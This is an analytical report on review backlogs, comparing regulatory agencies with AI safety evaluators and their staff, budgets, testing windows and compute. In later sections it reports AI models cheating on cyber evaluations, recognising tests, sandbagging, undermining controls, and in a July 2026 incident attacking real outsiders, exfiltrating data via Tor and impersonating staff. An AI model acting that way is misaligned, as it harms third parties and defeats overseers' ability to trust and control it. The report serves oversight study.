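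Cities can also avoid the deadline by declaring an application incomplete. Suppose a city takes 25 days to send a list of missing items and the applicant needs 45 days to supply them. Three rounds take 210 days without the city missing a deadline. Each request takes the city little work and stops the clock, so if the overload explanation is right, overloaded planners should make more of them. But a city that opposes new housing can use the same method, so a long list of missing items doesn't prove that its planners are short of time.

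The legislature has responded by restricting the requests. Cities must publish a checklist of what they require, and they cannot later ask for items they left out of their first letter. A law of June 2025 exempted much new housing in built-up areas from environmental review, so the approval clock starts sooner. The law also extended the 60-day limit to housing projects that a city must approve if they meet the written rules.

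Automatic approval suits these simpler cases best. California applies it to small second homes on existing plots when a city fails to act within 60 days. The city checks the plans against fixed standards, and an inspector still visits during construction. The harm from an unread application is therefore limited, and someone is likely to catch a serious mistake before anyone moves in.

In October 2025 California added outside review for building plans. If a city expects to take more than 30 days to check the plans for a building of up to ten homes, or does take longer, the applicant can hire a licensed architect or engineer to check them. The city then has ten business days to issue the permit or explain what is wrong. This adds review capacity at the applicant's expense, and the city still makes the final decision. But as with notified bodies, the applicant chooses and pays the checker, who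 may want to be hired again. It is too early to know how often applicants will use the law.

### Whether money alone clears a backlog

The four systems differ in who pays and in what happens when the reviewer is late.

| Review | Who pays | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Applicant, by the hour | Under the 2025 order, billing stops at a cap |
| New chemicals before 2016 | Mostly taxpayers | The company can start production |
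| New chemicals since 2016 | Mostly taxpayers, with a small fee | The company waits |
| Medical devices in the EU | Manufacturer, by contract | The manufacturer waits, though old certificates may be extended |
| Housing in California | Mostly the applicant, through fees | Some projects win approval, and some applicants can hire a checker |

In all four fields, much of the delay happens outside the reviewer's office, and official review times exclude some of it, as they do in environmental review. The NRC counts from the day it accepts an application, the EPA pauses its review period, and California's cities can send applications back before the time limit starts to run.

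The EPA's chemicals programme is the best test of whether more money speeds up reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), the programme's funding rose 61%, from an average of $59.7 million a year between 2016 and 2022 to $96.4 million in 2025. The agency finished 147 notices in 2022 and 148 in 2025. This comparison understates the effect of the money, because the funding also pays for evaluating existing chemicals, prices and salaries rose, and 2024 was a better year. The Congressional Research Service still warns that extra money may not speed up complex reviews.

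Companies' fees also added little. The EPA collected between $2.7 million and $5.5 million in most years, though it had expected $20 million a year. The fee for a new chemical is now $37,000, so 175 notices would bring in about $6.5 million even without discounts for small companies. Drug companies pay the FDA far more per application. The EPA's fee income is also uncertain. Its authority to charge fees was due to lapse in September 2026, and Congress extended it only until 11 December (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). An agency can't easily recruit toxicologists, who need long training, on funding that may stop within months.

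The EPA's backlog may have more than one cause. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) cited both limited resources and inefficient review processes, and noted that the agency had reduced its workforce. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) found that the new-chemicals division did not follow most recommended management practices. By February 2026, the division had carried out neither of GAO's two recommendations.

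In Europe, by contrast, manufacturers were willing to pay for reviews from the start, but too few firms (called notified bodies) were approved to do them. The number of certificates rose once more firms were approved. Further hiring would now help less. If a certificate takes 15 months and notified bodies account for 42% of that time, doubling their speed would cut the total to about 12 months, unless their questions also cause some of the manufacturers' delay.

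Money did not limit the NRC's reviews in the same way, because applicants paid for the hours. Its second review of a NuScale design was faster mainly because the design was familiar. The EPA cleared its backlog in 2019 and 2020 with roughly the same staff by approving more chemicals without restrictions, while receiving fewer submissions. Counting silence as approval would clear a backlog at no cost to the agency, as it did for chemicals before 2016, but the public would bear the risk of anything reviewers had not examined.

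## AI evaluators' staff, money and testing time

The FDA's drug centre had 2,395 employees in 2005. AI evaluators have far fewer staff, and public figures on their spending and testing time cover only a few years and have many gaps. But UK AISI has run experiments that varied its computing budget and measured how much its findings changed.

### Staff and budgets

UK AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy, strategy and operations teams. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, so it may not have to pay for all its computing power from its own budget.

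CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. That figure may be lower because the loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026.

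When the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, but that number includes lawyers, economists and administrators who do no testing. The office also gets outside technical help, including from METR.

The size of METR and Apollo Research is harder to determine because neither is a public body with a published appropriation. Since the autumn, each has committed six people to work inside a single developer. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it model access and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations and its own research. METR therefore has no fees to lose if a developer dislikes a report, but it could lose that access and those tokens.

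### What a fully equipped CAISI would cost

IFP estimated what CAISI would need to do the work that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. A limited centre would cost $26 million a year. It would run its main tests on new American and foreign models, covering risks such as cyberattacks and help with weapons, and write basic standards. A fully equipped centre would cost $84 million. It would test more thoroughly and more often, and do the rest of a long list of tasks.

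Most of the money is for people. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and a full cost of about $350,000 per person. It allowed one support worker for every six to ten technical staff and added 10% for other overheads. It then added 10% of the resulting sum for contractors and grants and 8% for computing power. The total is roughly:

annual cost = staff × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18

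Working backwards from each budget gives the number of staff it would pay for.

| Version of CAISI | Annual budget | Staff, including support | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026 | $15 million | about 33 | $1.0 million |
| Limited | $26 million | about 57 | $1.8 million |
| Fully equipped | $84 million | about 185 | $5.7 million |

The first row shows only what the money would buy under IFP's assumptions. CAISI may divide its spending differently, but the figures fit Transformer's comparison with UK AISI.

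IFP checked its staffing levels against existing evaluators such as UK AISI, so its estimate is closer to the cost of a similar American institute than to a calculation of how much testing the risks require. IFP also acknowledges that the flat salary it assumes for all staff is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers.

The assumption about how long tests last matters more. IFP expects most of the early work to go into building sets of tests, which it thinks could run for many years before needing major updates. The people who built them could then run them. Cyber tests seem to stop being useful much sooner. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that leading models were scoring highly on routine cyber tests, which makes it hard to tell the models apart. If tests last a year or two, their builders would have to keep making new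 ones, and $84 million would pay for less testing than IFP expects.

Harder tests can also be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a test of whether models can find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal thought he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, at least as much as the computing allowance in the first row of the table.

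The president requested $27 million for CAISI in the fiscal year 2027 budget, close to the figure in IFP's limited version. The administration prepared the request before Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 were released. A House bill would authorise $20 million, the most that House rules allowed and enough for about 44 people on IFP's assumptions. Another draft bill would authorise $100 million, but Transformer reported that its sponsors had not introduced it. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Drug companies make similar requests when they negotiate the FDA's fees, because they want reviewers who can keep up.

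### Lost directors and unpublished reports

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has been acting director since then.

In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In July, however, UK AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In the autumn, officials asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted anonymously in the ABC News report.

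These events have reduced CAISI's independence more than its capacity. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) that independent evaluation requires the means to run and repeat tests, a stable institution, and the freedom to judge and publish without undue influence. An evaluator can have any one of these without the others. CAISI's small budget limits how much it can test, while a temporary loan and the loss of two directors make it less stable. The publication ban and the White House reporting line restrict its freedom.

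Transformer's sources said that CAISI was still testing frontier models in the summer, so the drop in its public reports did not mean that its capacity had collapsed. A bigger budget would not bring the reports back, and permission to publish them would not add testers.

An evaluator that loses its independence can also lose capacity if specialists leave because nobody will read or act on their work. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted it, yet Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision. ABC News mentions departures from the centre but doesn't give the reasons.

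Critics of CAISI's move towards the White House fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, leaving CAISI with more testers but less freedom to report what they find.

An evaluator that lacks capacity can also lose its independence. In a 2025 joint exercise of government AI institutes, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute wrote test tasks and translated data into Swahili. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. In all three published joint exercises, the lead institutes also ran the models.

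### How long outside testers get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists only testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed, and it ends in April 2026. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain mistakes. The table gives the main entries since 2024.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time | Other details |
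|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" | Black-box access only |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Invited individuals | About two and a half months | Unfinished versions; individual access periods unclear |
| o1-mini and o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 12 and 6 days | Testing ended three days before release |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | METR published its report in April |
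| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier version of the model |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | OpenAI and METR gave different figures |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | First access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Under a week each | UK AISI tested an early version |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | First findings ten days after access |
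| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI, CAISI | 8 days; a week | CAISI had at least 2–3 days for attacks on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI, CAISI | 3 working days; a week | Apollo Research gave no formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Biology tests on two early versions |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models says at least 20 working days of testing is appropriate for most serious risks. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 working days, and most later tests were shorter. Outside testers had longer with GPT-4o and perhaps Gemini 1.5 Pro, but many were individuals trying unfinished versions, and it is unclear how long each one had.

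METR had more time with OpenAI's models in 2025 than in 2024, so the table does not show a steady decline. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models was short throughout, and shortest for the newest one, Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators also do different jobs. Eight days may be enough to run a prepared set of biology questions but not to build a new test of deception.

Apollo Research had little time to test Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version of the model on 24 January and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected to need a significant amount of time to develop the experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. Declining was probably better than publishing a weak result that readers might have taken as reassurance.

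METR published results for o3, but tested it only with simple scaffolds. A summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as expecting higher scores with more elicitation effort. METR's score is therefore a minimum estimate of what o3 can do.

Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic itself described "fairly short notice" and a very rapid turnaround.

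By July 2026, some testers told Axios that their time had fallen from weeks to days. Researchers often shared one connection to a model with other testers, and they soon reached the developer's usage limit, so they could not run large evaluations before the release. Axios did not name most of these testers or give figures, so it is hard to tell how common the problem was. Their account fits the table, which has no recent test of more than two weeks.

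### More computing power, different findings

Shorter tests should miss more, but the table doesn't show this because it compares different models, and nobody tested the same one for both a week and a month. UK AISI's computing experiments come closer to showing it, because the institute gave the same models the same tasks and changed only how many tokens they could use. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) dates the main results to 3 July.

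This work began with a study that UK AISI ran with Irregular and described in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The two organisations raised the limits on their private cyber tests far above the usual level, to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns (rounds of action) at Irregular. Earlier models' performance had soon levelled off as their budgets grew, but models released around November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

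In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many additional tokens as the last. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the pattern continued, raising the rate another 25 points would take a budget of about 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

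In AISI's July results, raising the token cap from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated task length for the leading models from about 2 hours to 14, and for one slightly older model from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. In the same results, scores on two sets of software tasks rose by about 25% as the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens, and scores on maths and academic questions rose by about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million.

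A small token budget also made progress look slower, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Using a cap of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper when AISI allowed 50 million tokens, which would shorten a 4.7-month doubling time to about 2.9 months. A government relying on tests with the lower cap could badly overestimate how long it has to prepare.

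Even with larger token budgets, evaluators have not yet reached the limit of what models can do. Claude Mythos Preview's performance on simulated network attacks was still improving when AISI gave it 100 million tokens. AISI says week-long tasks can take billions of tokens, so that budget is too small to test whether a model could complete them.

These results are the best evidence so far that an evaluator's resources change what it finds, and the cyber results are the strongest. However, METR's work suggests that the gains may not continue for every software task, and scores on a health benchmark levelled off early. AISI could not separate the effect of the models from that of the scaffolding, which included a tool that helped agents keep track of long histories. Engineers had to build that tool, so a larger computing budget without engineers would have achieved less. The experiments also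 measured ability, and a higher score doesn't always change a decision about releasing a model.

At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's average test run cost about $10 in computing power, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000 per model, which CAISI could afford many times over. At 1.25 billion tokens per attempt and the same price per token, the cost would rise to about $250,000 per model, so an evaluator with a $1 million computing budget could test only four models.

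A shared connection can limit testing even when the evaluator has plenty of money. Suppose a developer lets outside testers use 10 million tokens a minute between them. If each of those 1,000 attempts uses its full 50 million tokens, the evaluation takes one tester about three and a half days. If three testers share the connection, it takes more than ten days, which is longer than many of the periods in the table. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the same three testers would each finish in about half a day. Testers in a hurry therefore have a strong reason to use the smaller cap, which makes models look less capable.

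### Making evaluators' hours go further

UK AISI has published several tools that reduce the work each evaluation takes. Inspect Scout searches transcripts. Transect, a newer tool, helps a person follow an agent's work, choose what to read closely, and check an interpretation against the transcript. CAISI and METR already use AI reviewers in a similar way.

Another AISI tool, optstop, saves computing power by stopping tests once the estimate is precise enough and continuing those where the result is still uncertain. Estimating a model's pass rate on a task with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes about 100 attempts if the model passes half the time, but only 19 if it passes 95% of the time. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tasks 95% of the time and the other 20 half the time. A tester who knew this in advance would need about 3,500 attempts, compared with 10,000 if every task got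 100. Real savings are smaller, because the tester has to find out which tasks are uncertain along the way.

AI tools help most with work that evaluators can easily check, such as finding suspicious passages in a transcript. They help less with deciding what to test, building a realistic task or judging how dangerous a result is. IFP expects evaluators to read hundreds of pages of model output to check whether a model solved a problem or guessed. An AI reviewer can reduce this reading, but it can miss types of cheating that nobody has described to it.

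Evaluating models is also becoming more work. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models were also getting better at recognising tests, so evaluators have to work out how a model would behave when it doesn't think it is being tested. It is therefore unclear whether an evaluator can now do more reviews of the same depth than it could two years ago.

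### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their organisations. These "embedded" evaluators would see how developers train, test and use their models, instead of receiving a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on company controls that testers cannot examine through ordinary access to a model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it.

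Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work with access similar to an employee's. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and office space, but that Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings.

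OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, on 16 November. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning.

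Six people working for four months provide about 500 person-days of testing, compared with 30 for the same six people in a one-week test. Dividing the 500 among the four questions still leaves about 125 for each. In the queueing section's illustrative model, where a flaw takes 300 person-days to find on average, the chance of finding it rises from about 10% with 30 person-days to 34% with 125. Embedded staff may also be more productive, since they can ask colleagues at the company how something works.

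Developers can still limit the evidence the public sees. METR's first report under its closer arrangements with Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and to say whether a finding depended on that material.

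Readers therefore know more than if Anthropic had removed the evidence silently, but they have to trust METR's judgement, which they cannot check. OpenAI had similar control over the June review of GPT-5.6 Sol, because its communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the developers they review, and no payment that depends on what they find. Anthropic's right to remove material seems hard to reconcile with full editorial control, although companies have legitimate secrets to protect.

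The request about evaluators' other business with AI developers could shrink the supply of evaluators, because large consulting firms that could provide many staff may also want to sell developers other services. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of audit providers without lowering their quality among the most urgent challenges.

The commitments also vary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September. The rules of Apollo's pilot limit what its team can see, though Apollo can explain those limits publicly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have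 little influence on developers' decisions.

Embedding also takes staff away from other work. METR lists nine reports on individual models in 2025 but only two between January and September 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Over the same period in 2026, it completed one broad assessment of company risks and started another. METR may have changed its approach because it thinks tests of single models are less informative than they used to be. Whatever the reason, the closer reviews seem to have reduced the number of models it reviewed.

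### Whether access or staff is the tighter limit

Chan told Axios that short testing periods, limited connections and expensive tests all feel "downstream" of companies giving access voluntarily, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. On this view, hiring more evaluators will achieve little until developers are required to give access.

Much of the evidence suggests that hiring more staff would not remove some of the limits on AI safety reviews. More staff could not have given UK AISI more than three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, or given Apollo Research more time to design its experiments. A faster team would still have to wait its turn on a shared connection. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify developers' claims about keeping control of their models. Extra staff would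 not solve that problem either, because they would have the same limited information.

A comparison of the two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, suggests that staff size matters too. Both had about a week with Claude Opus 4.5, so they have had similar amounts of time in at least one case. Transformer reported that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found but none that CAISI had. UK AISI's larger staff is one likely reason, but CAISI may also have had less access to those models or given its findings to the developers privately.

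When a model's files are public, anyone can test it, so staff limit evaluators more than access does. Three of METR's 15 listed model reports cover Chinese models that it tested without their developers' involvement. How many public models an evaluator tests, and how thoroughly, depends mostly on its staff and computing power.

Staff can also prepare tests before access begins, as UK AISI's do. A prepared team may get more done in six working days of access than an unprepared team would in three weeks.

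As access widens, a shortage of staff will probably limit evaluators more than a lack of access. If each of the five American developers that have agreed to government testing hosted six outside evaluators all year, the work would take 30 people, about as many as CAISI's 2026 budget pays for. Those evaluators would have to know how to test advanced models, and developers also hire people with that skill.

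## Whether AI reviews have grown in scope

If spare time or overload leads AI evaluators to ask for more, the range of what they test should have changed as their staff and workload changed. Evaluators do not appear to publish how many requests they send to developers, so the next best evidence is in their founding documents, task lists and progress reports. Clear scope creep is hard to find at UK AISI or CAISI. UK AISI has taken on more subjects, mostly for good reasons. CAISI's official list covers fewer kinds of harm than it used to, but it now includes foreign models.

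An institute can study a subject without testing every new model for it, so a longer list of publications doesn't prove that each review has grown in scope.

### UK AISI: a narrower name and more questions

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to work on both the safety and the security of AI, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The institute's first published tests, from April 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024). By November 2024, it was also testing models' effects on society.

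In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Beaumont (2025), described the new remit as clearer and more focused, but also listed several new lines of testing. The institute had built a test for early signs of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, and had tried ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. It had also run a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants.

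The range of topics under review has kept growing. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, which lists posts dated February 2024 to October 2026, includes work on fraud, child sexual abuse material, flattery by chatbots, whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, and whether models would sabotage safety research.

Most of this work still fits the five areas of 2024, which have barely grown in number, but it covers many more questions. Self-replication, for example, is a new question about autonomous systems. The number of questions measures workload better than the number of areas, because staff have to build a separate test for each question.

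### CAISI: fewer harms, more foreign models

The American institute started with a broader remit. In November 2023 the U.S. Commerce Department assigned it to write standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to help researchers study emerging risks and known impacts. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also lists algorithmic discrimination and privacy. The institute's May 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

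NIST tested a narrower set of risks than it wrote about. Its June 2024 plan gave priority to abilities that could threaten national security and left other subjects, such as detecting AI-generated content, to written guidance (NIST, 2024).

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it six tasks, listed in the U.S. Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The tasks no longer included work on discrimination, privacy or the authentication of AI-generated content. CAISI was told to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It was also told to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the spread of foreign AI, look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' models, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation.

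| | Subjects at the start | Added by late 2026 | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, autonomous systems, then effects on society | Self-replication, sandbagging, sabotage, fraud, attacks on outsiders during a task | Bias, freedom of speech |
| CAISI | National security, public safety, individual rights | Foreign models, backdoors, international competition | Discrimination, privacy, authenticating AI-generated content |

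NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the six tasks almost word for word under the centre's latest name. The new name probably follows from a presidential order of September 2026 that, according to a White House fact sheet, replaced the term "artificial intelligence". Models became much better at hacking between the two lists, but CAISI's official scope did not change.

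### The jobs in the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI more to do, though its recommendations are not legally binding. IFP combined the plan's tasks with those in Lutnick's announcement and sorted them into four groups. IFP's description names about fourteen separate jobs, including building weapons-related tests, running hackathons, advising on what intelligence agencies should collect, protecting AI companies' intellectual property, and helping to set up a centre where banks and utilities can share reports of AI-enabled attacks.

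On IFP's assumptions, CAISI's 2026 budget would pay for about 33 people, including support staff, or between two and three per task. IFP expects that with $26 million, CAISI would skip the hackathons and the joint research with DARPA, the military's research agency, do little on threat reports or intelligence, and keep most of its core testing. On this forecast, a staff shortage reduces the number of tasks CAISI takes on, and those furthest from testing models are cut first.

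Many of these jobs inform decisions other than whether to release a model. IFP gives the example of measuring how far American laboratories are ahead of Chinese ones, which bears on export controls. Checking a foreign model for backdoors helps an agency decide whether to use it in critical infrastructure. This work is useful, but it takes time from the same few specialists who are needed for pre-deployment evaluation.

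### The length of system cards

System cards are convenient for measuring scope because the large developers publish one with each major model, but the developers write the cards themselves, and readers cannot tell from a card's length what evaluators asked for.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was about 43 pages long. Its card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, three months later, was about 120 pages, and its card for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was more than 200. OpenAI's cards for GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025 were both about 60 pages. Both companies voluntarily let outsiders test their models, and often the same outsiders, so pressure from evaluators is unlikely to explain why Anthropic's cards grew almost fivefold while OpenAI's stayed the same length. Anthropic chose to write about more subjects, including the possible welfare of its models.

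The outside testing that the two companies disclosed changed differently. OpenAI relied largely on invited individuals for GPT-4o in 2024, but by 2026 it was using specialist organisations, with Gray Swan, Irregular and Apollo Research all testing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's longest card of those compared here, for Opus 4.6, came with some of the least extensive outside testing, so its length was a misleading guide to the review behind it.

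### Which additions were creep

The table applies the two-question test for scope creep to each addition. The judgements are debatable, especially in the middle rows.

| Addition | Had the risk changed? | What could the answer change? | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication and sandbagging (UK AISI) | Yes, agents had become more capable | Release, and how far to trust other tests | Justified |
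| Simulated attacks on outsiders (UK AISI) | Yes, after the July incident | Release and internal use | Justified |
| Fraud and cybercrime (UK AISI) | Probably | Safeguards and policing, seldom release | Justified as separate research |
| Flattery and persuasion (UK AISI) | Partly | Training methods and public policy | Arguable |
| Foreign models (CAISI) | Yes, the best open models had moved closer to the frontier | Export controls and government purchases | Justified, but only partly a safety review |
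| Productivity at work (UK AISI) | Not a safety risk | Employment policy | Creep, if it took testers' time |

Sandbagging is the clearest case, because a model that hides its abilities can make every other test misleading. The row on foreign models is based partly on UK AISI's measurements. In July 2026 the institute found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

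The productivity study, a pilot that the institute ran in early 2026 with the government's Future of Work Unit, is the best candidate for scope creep. Measuring how much faster office staff work with AI would not help a developer judge whether a model is safe to release. But it was one pilot, and the institute may have run it just because another part of government wanted its help.

Evidence that review findings change decisions comes mostly from the institutes themselves. Beaumont reported that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the findings as informing day-to-day contact with AI companies. Tests of safeguards therefore lead to repairs. Neither source gives an example of a developer stopping a release because of a test on flattery or persuasion.

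Evaluators rarely announce that they have retired a test, and none of UK AISI's posts between February 2024 and October 2026 does so. The clearest retirements in AI testing are still OpenAI's two hidden-instruction evaluations. One of UK AISI's subjects has disappeared, at least as a label. Three posts between August 2024 and February 2025 were labelled "Safety Cases", meaning structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, and none has been since. An institute can also drop a test without announcing it, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that evaluators only add tests.

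### What changed after the July incident

The regulatory ratchet predicts that accidents will produce new requirements, that some of these will fit the accident badly, and that few will ever be removed. UK AISI's response to the July 2026 incident is the best test of this so far.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) gives several causes for the agents' misconduct. Staff had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, to see what the models could do at their most capable. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people, because this had not seemed necessary. In some runs, a setup error also made the task look impossible to the agent within the rules. The misconduct began on 25 July. The institute's general security monitoring caught it only on 28 July, when data started leaving through Tor, a network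 that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

AISI promised three changes, each matching one of these causes. Staff would have to justify giving agents internet access, which had been the default for these cyber tests. Live monitoring would make it possible to block an action during a test. Evaluators would also check that agents could solve each task by the intended route, and would plan on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. AISI reported that it had made the changes by 1 October, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

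This response only partly fits the ratchet. A single accident did lead to several new requirements, but they addressed the accident much more directly than the rule on proving that drugs work addressed the thalidomide disaster. The institute already used the internet controls in its other evaluations. The incident report also describes the opposite of a ratchet in the years before, when AISI accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

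It is too early to know whether the controls will outlast their usefulness. Anyone who relaxes them will take the blame for the next incident, which favours keeping them. But the institute wants its tests to resemble what a real attacker could do, and restrictions make the tests less realistic. Most regulators don't have this reason to loosen their rules.

The new requirements have spread beyond the institute. In November 2026 the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises testers to limit agents' permissions, use credentials that expire quickly, and practise emergency shutdowns. The advice concentrates on higher-risk tests, such as those in which agents can run code or testers have turned off safeguards, so it does not add work to every evaluation. Other testers also need these precautions. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026)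 reports that in October, agents in an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed a research group's website and impersonated its staff, but did not get any private data.

UK AISI also added a line of research. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the original test in simulation. The model often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as evidence against a model even when its reasoning shows that it suspects a test. Following this advice would change how evaluators interpret existing tests but would not add new ones.

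Accidents can also reduce testing. Anthropic paused external evaluations after incidents involving its own models and did not say when they would resume, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*. Anthropic paused internal tests only briefly.

In October 2026, AISI proposed working with developers on good practice for the period before a model is finished, because risks now appear during development. This work would be voluntary, but it is the addition to reviews most likely to become a requirement. AISI expects that the practices could later inform formal technical standards, and a committee would have to agree to remove a practice from a standard.

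### Slack or scarcity

UK AISI had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff, and the range of subjects it covers grew over the same period. This pattern fits the spare-time explanation, but the government may equally have hired people because it wanted new subjects covered.

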